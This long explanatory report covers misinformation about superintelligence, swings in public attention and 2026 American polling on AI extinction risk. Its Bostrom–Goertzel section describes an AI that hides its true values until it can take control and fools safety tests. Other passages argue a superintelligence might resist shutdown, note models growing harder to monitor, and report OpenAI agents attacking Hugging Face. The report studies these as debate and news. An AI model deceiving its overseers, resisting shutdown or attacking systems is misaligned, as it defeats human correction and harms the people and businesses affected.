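# Public attention to superintelligence and how communication can correct false beliefs about it

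## What counts as a false belief about superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much more capable than humans in nearly all respects. It does not exist yet, and people disagree about whether it ever will. A common definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the case for worrying about it. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch defines it as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom explains in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is smart in only one domain. The scientific community can do things that no single person can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as one mind and nobody can hold a real-time conversation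 with it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding idea than superintelligence. It means AI that can reason and act across about as wide a range of tasks as a human, though it might be no better than an ordinary person at any of them. Arguments about AGI often turn into arguments about superintelligence because many people expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, but a claim can be true of AGI and false of superintelligence. Opinion polls also use the term "superhuman AI", which usually means superintelligence.

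Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The argument that superintelligence poses such a risk does not assume that it would be malicious. In a 2017 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres compared humanity to an ant colony on a building site. Construction workers routinely kill ants without hating them, and Torres argued that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human goals could likewise wipe out humanity without hating it.

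Misinformation is a false claim in circulation, whatever the speaker intends. When someone spreads it to deceive, it is disinformation. A false belief is misinformation that a person accepts. Suppose a company spokesman announces something he knows is untrue, a journalist repeats it in good faith, and a reader believes it. The spokesman has spread disinformation, the journalist has spread misinformation, and the reader has a false belief.

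Seth Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) is the first extended study of how all this applies to superintelligence. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. According to the institute's *October Newsletter* of that year, researchers had studied the debates over global warming in great detail but had hardly looked at those over AI. He therefore took most of his evidence from psychology and political science, especially work on global warming.

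Baum divides the remedies into preventing false claims from spreading and correcting them in people who have already heard them. He prefers prevention because accepting a correction does not erase the false claim from memory, and the claim can still affect a person's reasoning. His preventive measures range from educating prominent speakers to legal requirements, and his corrective ones from advance warnings to detailed refutations. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, he had to improvise on prevention because the research he drew on deals mainly with correction.

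Either remedy requires deciding which claims are false, which is harder for superintelligence than for most subjects. Baum notes that psychologists usually study false beliefs that clear evidence contradicts, such as the beliefs that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, that vaccines cause autism, and that Listerine prevents colds. Superintelligence is a possible future technology that few people have studied and that may not resemble anything that exists now. Baum therefore separates claims that are already clearly false from claims that may later turn out to be false, while granting that there is a continuum between them.

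### Pinker's missing projects

Baum's example of a clearly false claim comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which Popular Science adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI". His reasons were that an AGI would be commercially dubious and that "the concept is barely coherent".

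Baum answered with his own survey from the year before, which had identified 45 AGI projects across many countries. Google had bought one of the developers, DeepMind, for £400 million in 2014, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had $1 billion in pledges. Both said openly that they were working on AGI. The Human Brain Project, with $1 billion from the European Commission, did not say so, but Baum included it because some researchers treat simulating the brain as a branch of the field. Another project, MicroPsi, was at Pinker's own university. As for the concept, Baum pointed to its intellectual history, research journal and professional society.

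Two organisations that say they are working on AGI are enough to refute "no projects", even if the Human Brain Project doesn't belong on the list. But Baum goes too far in calling everything in Pinker's sentence after "as far as I know" clearly false. A journal and a society show that people find a concept useful, but not that it is coherent. Pinker doubts the concept because he takes intelligence to be a collection of separate abilities, each with its own knowledge behind it. Since he sees no single quantity to exceed, he finds it nonsensical to ask when a machine will "exceed human-level intelligence". He may well be wrong, but a list of projects doesn't refute that argument. He also granted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that human-level AI was possible in principle, and asked whether anyone would find it a sensible goal.

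By late 2026, companies' public statements are enough to show that they aim to build superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, writes of approaching superintelligence, and asks for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic has also called for limits, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, but a company that proposes safety thresholds for developing superintelligence is plainly working towards it. A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect the companies to fail.

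### Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum uses a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who both take superintelligence seriously, to discuss claims whose truth nobody can yet establish. The two disagree about whether humans would find out in time that an AI had dangerous aims. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) sets out the dispute step by step.

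Bostrom imagines an AI whose values resemble human values without quite matching them. While the AI is weak, the mismatch does not show, because it can only do simple tasks and people like the results. As it gets smarter, it works out that its values differ from those of its makers, who would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own values. So it pretends to share theirs until it is strong enough to take control, and then pursues the values it had all along. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It is a problem for safety testing, because a dangerous AI that understood the test would behave well, just as a safe one would.

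Goertzel disputes the middle of that story, where an AI of middling intelligence would have to keep up its pretence in front of people who are still smarter than it and in charge of it. Its lies would quickly get complicated. He thinks the AI would much more likely do something its makers disliked before it had learned that they disliked it, let alone learned to hide it. They would notice, and reprogram it or turn it off. Goertzel didn't name this view, so Baum and colleagues called it the sordid stumble.

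Goertzel gives the reasoning behind it in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argues that, for a system with little spare computing power, learning to have human values is simpler than learning to fake them. He compares this to people who live in an alien culture and very often end up adopting it sincerely. His thesis covers only a system that is taught human values consistently and thoroughly as it develops toward human-level intelligence, and that has few resources beyond what its teachers' requests demand, so it doesn't apply to an AI with a great deal of spare capacity. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), Goertzel concedes that his theses are "far from definitively proven", though he thinks they are more solid than Bostrom's.

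A good deal hangs on who is right. Baum and colleagues built the dispute into a risk model in which the probability of catastrophe is the product of six others:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

P₁, for instance, is the probability that a self-improving AI of the relevant kind is possible. The argument about deception affects P₃, which concerns containment and gets smaller the easier it is for people to read an AI's values early on. Because the model multiplies the probabilities, halving P₃ halves the estimated risk. They say the numbers they put into the model are illustrations without rigorous support. They also point out that the dispute covers only the AI's skill at deceiving, and that human effort matters too, because a clumsy deceiver can succeed if nobody is looking hard.

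Bostrom and Goertzel cannot both be right about the same AI system, though Baum allows that some systems might behave as Bostrom expects and others as Goertzel does. More recently, OpenAI's November statement reported that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main criterion for letting developers past the first capability threshold. The reported difficulty fits Bostrom's view better than Goertzel's, but it is limited evidence because it comes from one company's remark, without figures, and a model can be hard to monitor without hiding anything.

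### Can an open claim be misinformation?

Baum applies the word "misinformation" to Pinker's claim about projects and to whichever of Bostrom's and Goertzel's claims turns out to be wrong. On the unresolved cases, he reasons that people either will or will not build superintelligence, so somebody is already wrong, even if nobody can say who.

The trouble is that people on each side can call the other side's view misinformation. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn can say this of Goertzel's view, and Goertzel can say it of theirs. People who are unworried about superintelligence also accuse those who are worried. Yorick Wilks, in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, calls superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belongs more to science fiction than to AI. Baum's own paper reappeared in a collection, *AI and the Singularity*, a few pages after one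 by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan titled "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes". A reader who agreed with Braga and Logan might well think that Baum's beliefs were the ones that needed correction.

Baum asks for "an extra degree of caution" before anyone labels a claim about superintelligence as misinformation. He says he does not want his paper to take positions on open debates, and he keeps returning to Pinker's remarks because he considers them so clearly false. He adds that unresolved claims need more careful analysis, including basic research on superintelligence.

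This is a sensible rule of conduct, but it doesn't fix the definition. One of the two definitions Baum quotes is "information that is initially presented as true but later found to be false". Under that wording, an unresolved claim is not misinformation yet, because nobody has found it to be false. People use the label to mark a particular view as wrong, and knowing that some view in a dispute must be wrong doesn't tell them which one. Baum is also not always neutral. He describes many of Pinker's remarks about superintelligence as clearly misinformed, not only the one about projects, and suggests "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI" as a possible message. Much of what Pinker writes on the subject is argument about what intelligence is and what an AI would want, and informed people still disagree about both.

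It is better to reserve "misinformation" for claims that the evidence already shows to be false. An open claim is one that the evidence does not yet settle and on which informed people disagree. People can still be wrong about how settled an open claim is. Anyone who says that scientists have proved or refuted the treacherous turn is saying something false today, whether Bostrom or Goertzel turns out to be right. A correction can fix that mistake without taking a side.

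### Sorting three statements

The claim that nobody is trying to build superintelligence is false. Baum's list of AGI projects did not strictly prove this in 2018, because a developer can aim for AGI and stop there. But Baum could already quote the website of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose main goal since the age of about 15 had been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. OpenAI's 2026 statement rules out the claim. Whether anyone will succeed in building superintelligence is a separate question that remains open.

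Whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off is also an open question. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses that form the first half of the case that it would. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, because those help with almost anything. Staying switched on is an obvious candidate, because an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand counts fewer of them when it is off. The second half comes from the *Treacherous Turn* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, which claims that an agent past a certain level of capability could resist successfully.

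Pinker questioned this in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), asking why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who fear AI are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto it. Bostrom agrees that intelligence does not dictate goals. Pinker infers that engineers could just as easily design an AI with no urge to dominate anyone. Bostrom would reply that an AI doesn't need such an urge to resist being shut down, since nearly any goal gives it a reason to stay on. The disagreement therefore depends on whether engineers can give a very capable AI goals that don't give it this reason. No superintelligence exists to test this on, and experiments with present AI systems are evidence about different systems. It is therefore much easier to defend the claim that a superintelligence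 might resist than the claim that it will.

"The benefits justify the risk" is a value judgement, though people can hold false beliefs about the facts behind it, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how large the benefits would be. Baum notes that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, so declining to build one could also end in disaster. But two people could agree on every fact, including a one-in-twenty chance that superintelligence would kill everyone and a near certainty that it would otherwise cure most diseases, and still disagree without either being misinformed, because one of them might think that nobody has the right to take such a gamble for other people. Campaigners who set out to change minds on this point are doing legitimate politics, but they should not call it correction. OpenAI treats a closely related question, how far superintelligence should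 exceed human intelligence, as "one that society must answer".

### Whose beliefs matter

How much damage a false belief does depends on who holds it, and Baum lists the audiences in approximate order of importance. First are the groups that may be building superintelligence. If they are wrong about the treacherous turn, they may misjudge how risky their own system is. Next are the institutions around those groups: the companies and universities that house the work, its public and private funders, and the regulators and review boards that could restrain it. Then come prominent voices, including safety and policy specialists, AI researchers who work on other things, public intellectuals and celebrities. They reach the public, and some of them also talk privately to developers and officials. Baum does not turn this list into a formal ranking. He says that people who want to reduce misinformation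 should choose an audience based on the quality of their opportunities, which vary from person to person.

Baum wrote in 2018 that the lay public's significance for superintelligence "is not well established at this time". Private companies were doing most of the research, so the public had two possible roles, as citizens of governments that might regulate the companies and as their customers. Regulation was hypothetical then, but American voters now have an actual policy to form opinions about. In October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers such as OpenAI.

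## How superintelligence gains and loses public attention

American voters can form an opinion on how the federal government should police superintelligence developers only if they notice the subject, and public attention comes in bursts. A burst usually starts with an event or a statement. Journalists cover it, some of their readers look it up or talk about it, and most of them soon go back to other things. Occasionally, people stay interested in a subject and come to want the government to deal with it. The bursts matter to anyone who wants to correct false beliefs because many people first hear about superintelligence during one, from whoever is discussing it at the time.

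News coverage turns a specialist's statement into a public subject. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses McCombs and Shaw's 1972 idea of agenda setting, which is that editors influence what people think about by choosing what to cover. It also gives three conditions for an issue to become political: people must hold opposing positions on it, the media must cover it heavily, and it must resonate. AI has met the condition of heavy coverage for some time, as several studies have found a sharp increase in coverage.

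### Attention, concern and salience

Attention is how much people notice, search for, read and talk about a subject. Researchers often measure it with Google Trends, which scores a search phrase from 0 to 100 relative to the busiest point on the chart. A sharp peak can therefore represent very few searches if people searched for the phrase even less the rest of the time. Tracking a single phrase can also miss interest in the subject, because someone who has just read about a famous scientist's warning may well search for the scientist's name instead.

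Counting news stories has a similar problem, because a count of all stories about AI will greatly overstate the coverage of superintelligence. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals. Whether to slow AI development down or speed it up was one of the three main debates they identified. They also point out that "AI" can mean the software that picks posts for a social media feed, or a fake account that spreads them, and that entrepreneurs and journalists use the term to command attention.

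Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a Gallup poll in which 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Because the interviewer raises the subject, their answers don't show whether they had thought about it at all that month.

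Salience is how high a subject ranks among the problems people think important. The strictest way to measure it is to let people answer in their own words. Gallup asks Americans to name the "most important problem facing this country today", and in February 2026, 29% named some aspect of government or political leadership, according to FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*. The question records only each person's top concern, so an issue that worries nearly everyone a little can score close to zero. The December 2025 poll behind AP-NORC's *2026* was less strict and let people name up to five priorities for the government. About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44% immigration and 41% health care.

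Other pollsters read out a list of issues and ask how important each one is. This makes it easier for an issue to score highly, because a respondent can call every issue on the list extremely important. But respondents can't rate an issue that the pollster left off.

### The issue-attention cycle

In a 1972 essay about the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of public interest as an issue-attention cycle with five stages. In the pre-problem stage, the problem already exists and worries specialists, but not the public. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic event frightens people, but they are confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, they realise what fixing it would require, including giving up arrangements that many of them benefit from. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people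 get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and by then people's attention is usually shifting to a newer issue. In the post-problem stage, the subject gets only occasional bursts of interest, but still more attention than before its discovery, partly because the agencies and programmes that governments created in the meantime still operate.

Downs thought the problems most likely to go through this cycle are those that most people don't suffer from directly, that come from arrangements benefiting the majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting enough to stay in the news for long.

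A rising death toll can keep an epidemic in the news. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) traces Downs's first three stages in news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh: almost no stories beforehand, a surge at the onset, and growing emphasis on the danger as deaths accumulated. The tone kept getting more negative into June, although new cases were falling, because it followed the total number of deaths. Superintelligence has no death toll, and for most of its history as a public subject, journalists have had nothing to report except what people said about it.

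### From a book to a White House accord

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the newspapers in the summer of 2014, when the *Guardian* reviewed it. Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of AI stories in *The New York Times*, cited by Anthis and colleagues, provides some evidence about coverage in that period. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Nobody could separate the book's effect from that trend. The general public was still in something like Downs's pre-problem stage.

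Alarmed discovery came in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, left Google so that he could warn people about AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

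*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) charted worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025 and found a clear peak in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out. Interest grew over the whole period, though unevenly and from a very low base. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, where governments discussed catastrophic risks, had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero throughout. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI.

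A series of suicides linked to chatbots did move people to search. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, after the death of a man in Belgium, and again in October 2024, after news coverage of the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. They jumped sharply in August 2025, after news about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" rose at the same time, but Trippenbach and colleagues treat the small peak in "AI extinction" as a side effect of the suicide story.

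Trippenbach and colleagues explain the contrast with three psychological tendencies. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. A parent, for example, can imagine losing a child more easily than being outcompeted by a machine civilisation. The researchers acknowledge that they infer these effects from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. They also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which got Americans to pay attention to nuclear war. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and millions of viewers remembered the Second World War.

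A simpler explanation also fits the charts. The suicides were events, with victims and a lawsuit, so people who heard about them had a reason to look up what happened. The extinction statement was a one-sentence opinion about the future, and people who had read it had little left to look up. The charts don't show which explanation is correct. Trippenbach and colleagues describe search data as a limited stand-in for salience, because searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

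Three more attempts to get attention followed in 2025. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Trippenbach and colleagues say it got short-term media attention, but that this did not automatically become public engagement. Neither of the peaks they identify in searches for "AI extinction" coincides with its publication, although people who had heard of the scenario would more likely have searched for its title. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues predicted from theory that such a stark message would catch people's attention and then make most of them dismiss it. Their search data end in the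 month the book appeared. In October the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports building it.

Until 2026, news about superintelligence consisted entirely of people's statements about it. In July of that year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and the news was now about something AI systems had done to a real business. Warnings also came from inside and around the industry, including the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which put Bostrom's term, written as two words, in the title of a government document.

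This history fits Downs's cycle only partly. The alarm of 2023 looks like his second stage, including its confidence that the problem can be solved, since governments had organised an international summit within months. The fall in searches for "AI extinction" after May 2023 looks like the decline he described. Two of his conditions also hold, because few people feel harmed by superintelligence today and powerful companies benefit from the race to build it.

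Downs thought a problem is usually at its worst before the public discovers it, so people start paying attention late and stop while the problem is already improving. AI, by contrast, has become more capable throughout, and each new system or incident can alarm the public again. The record looks more like a series of bursts on a slowly rising base than a single rise and fall. Downs's cycle is hard to refute because it allows for later bursts in its post-problem stage and sets no durations, so almost any pattern of rises and falls can be made to fit it. His claim that interest drops once people see what they would have to sacrifice for a solution is more useful. For superintelligence, that sacrifice might be slower medical progress or a smaller lead over China, and most voters have not yet had to weigh it.

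### High concern, low salience

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Concern was high on almost every issue. About 60% of people were worried about AI's effect on human relationships, and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship with one. Around 60% of people were concerned about humans losing control of AI, roughly the same share as in a 2023 British government survey, despite two years of warnings.

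When people ranked problems without being prompted about AI, they put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues note that earlier surveys had also found that AI had low salience, and that the enormous growth in media coverage since then had not changed this.

They think this gap has political consequences. When the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials have more influence over what happens, and in their view the technology companies are well placed to win. They therefore want campaigners to make the issue more prominent to the public, and they tested which messages might do that. They are arguing for a particular campaign strategy, one that talks about jobs and children first, but the survey's ranking does not depend on that strategy being right.

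They argue that most people see AI as one of a set of pressures that make life harder and less secure, rather than as a separate problem, which makes the ranking less clear-cut. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than others, and focus groups talked about it in terms of respect and being replaceable. If they are right, someone who names unemployment as the country's biggest problem may be thinking partly of AI, but a pollster will record no interest in AI. The concern that polls miss in this way is more likely to be about jobs than extinction.

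By 2026, AI mattered more to American voters. Gizmodo reported a poll in which it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, but had risen more over the past year than any other issue, passing guns, child care, gas prices, abortion and climate change. Seismic had found climate change ranked above AI across its five countries, though the two polls asked different people different questions. Passing climate change is also less impressive than it sounds, because few voters make it a top priority. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports a telephone poll of 1,057 registered voters in October 2026, in which climate change came last of 11 topics, with 29% calling it extremely important to their vote.

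In the same poll, the economy and health care ranked highest, at 50% each, followed by the war in Iran at 47%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports those three as the leading priorities, and *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy came first in a Pew Research Center survey from the same month. Neither ranking shows much about AI directly. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026), published the day before the elections, offers a closer comparison, reporting that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

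Congressional staffers saw it the same way, at least in the spring. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. The survey was done before the attack on Hugging Face. Staffers can also misjudge voters, but their guesses matter because staffers help decide what a member of Congress spends time on.

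Part of Seismic's finding is out of date in 2026. AI is rising quickly among Americans' concerns, though after a summer and autumn of alarming news it still ranked well behind the cost of living. The American polls can't show whether the same is true in France or Poland, and they measure concern about AI as a whole. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community, but someone can oppose one because of electricity bills without ever having thought about superintelligence. The public can therefore pay more attention to AI without paying any more attention to the risk of extinction.

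### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics have long complained that superintelligence gets too much attention. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from before ChatGPT, experts said that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing current issues. One expert said that the vivid stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

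The complaint became much more prominent after the statements of 2023. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article a week later that called existential risk purely hypothetical. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

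Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public. They examined whether people who had just read about extinction cared less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

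Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

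The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
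| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The other is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which critics would predict but which narrowly misses significance. The fall did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each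 participant rate all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of only one per kind, so it was probably a fluke. Still, the lack of a consistent effect does not show that there is no effect, and Hoes's own wording is more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

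Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would have a larger impact than biased software. Some participants may have been using the impact scale to express how seriously they took a subject in general.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured individual opinions minutes after people read five headlines, and the ratings in the table let people be very worried about every risk at once. But an editor who gives the front page to extinction can't also give it to biased hiring software, and foundations' budgets and legislatures' sitting days are also limited. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected in 2023 that the focus on hypothetical harms moves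 resources and legislators' attention away from existing ones. The experiments can't refute her objection because they didn't test how institutions divide resources and attention.

The actions of governments and funders that autumn are mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Days later, three of the four sessions on risk at the Bletchley Park summit covered subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. On the day the summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on those harms. Nobody knows how much the foundations would have given, or what the summit would have discussed,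 if the Center for AI Safety had never published its statement.

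## What polls show and how the question shapes the answer

American pollsters repeatedly asked people about superintelligence in the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company heads. Most respondents were worried about AI, thought it was developing too fast and wanted the government to regulate it. But depending on the question, between 27% and 73% of Americans see AI as a threat to human survival, and between 21% and 82% would hold back more powerful systems until they are safe. Much of this variation comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they offered, so the polls contradict each other less than their headlines suggest.

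From 24 to 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly selected panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers.

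ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults, also from a randomly selected panel, from 9 to 13 October. They asked how great the risk was of each of several possible consequences of the growth of AI. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any danger on the list, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. CBS News had interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, and the headline of its *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

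The safest way to check whether these results are a reaction to the events of that summer is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That was up from 44% in April 2025 but about the same as in March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters and Ipsos found that 68% were worried about increased use of AI in 2023 and 73% in June 2026, according to Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. Concern was already high three years ago and has grown slowly. These questions are about AI in general, and fear of superintelligence may have changed differently.

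Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before the summer. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In October, two-thirds told ABC and its partners that the federal government was not doing enough.

### Asking about extinction

Four American polls from 2026, including one from Quinnipiac and one from ABC, asked about the end of humanity. The London firm Public First conducted the third for *Politico*, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists its results. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the fourth, a survey of registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*.

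| Source | Interviews in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned (38% very) |
| The Blaze | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher; 37% significant or higher; 17% almost certain |
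| ABC News | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How great is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |

The questions are paraphrased. Quinnipiac's figure is the highest because its question required the least confidence that AI will kill everyone. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of this can reasonably be very concerned about it, and "could potentially" means only that it might happen. Jain's figure is the lowest because voters had to think extinction likely to be counted.

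The *Politico* poll gives a high or a low figure depending on which answers are counted. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes *Politico*'s summary that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". That total includes the 26% who called the risk moderate. Without them it is 37%, close to ABC's 33%. A reader who sees only the headlines would think one pollster had found nearly twice as much fear as the other, when the gap is mainly due to *Politico* including the moderate answers.

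Headlines from different years are also easy to misread. YouGov found in March 2025 that 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. Comparing that with Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that fear doubled in eighteen months, because the two pollsters asked different questions. On a question about daily life that Quinnipiac repeated, the figure rose by only nine points over about the same period. The research group AI Impacts has found that changing the form in which people give their answer also changes the size of the risk they report.

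### Slowing, pausing and banning

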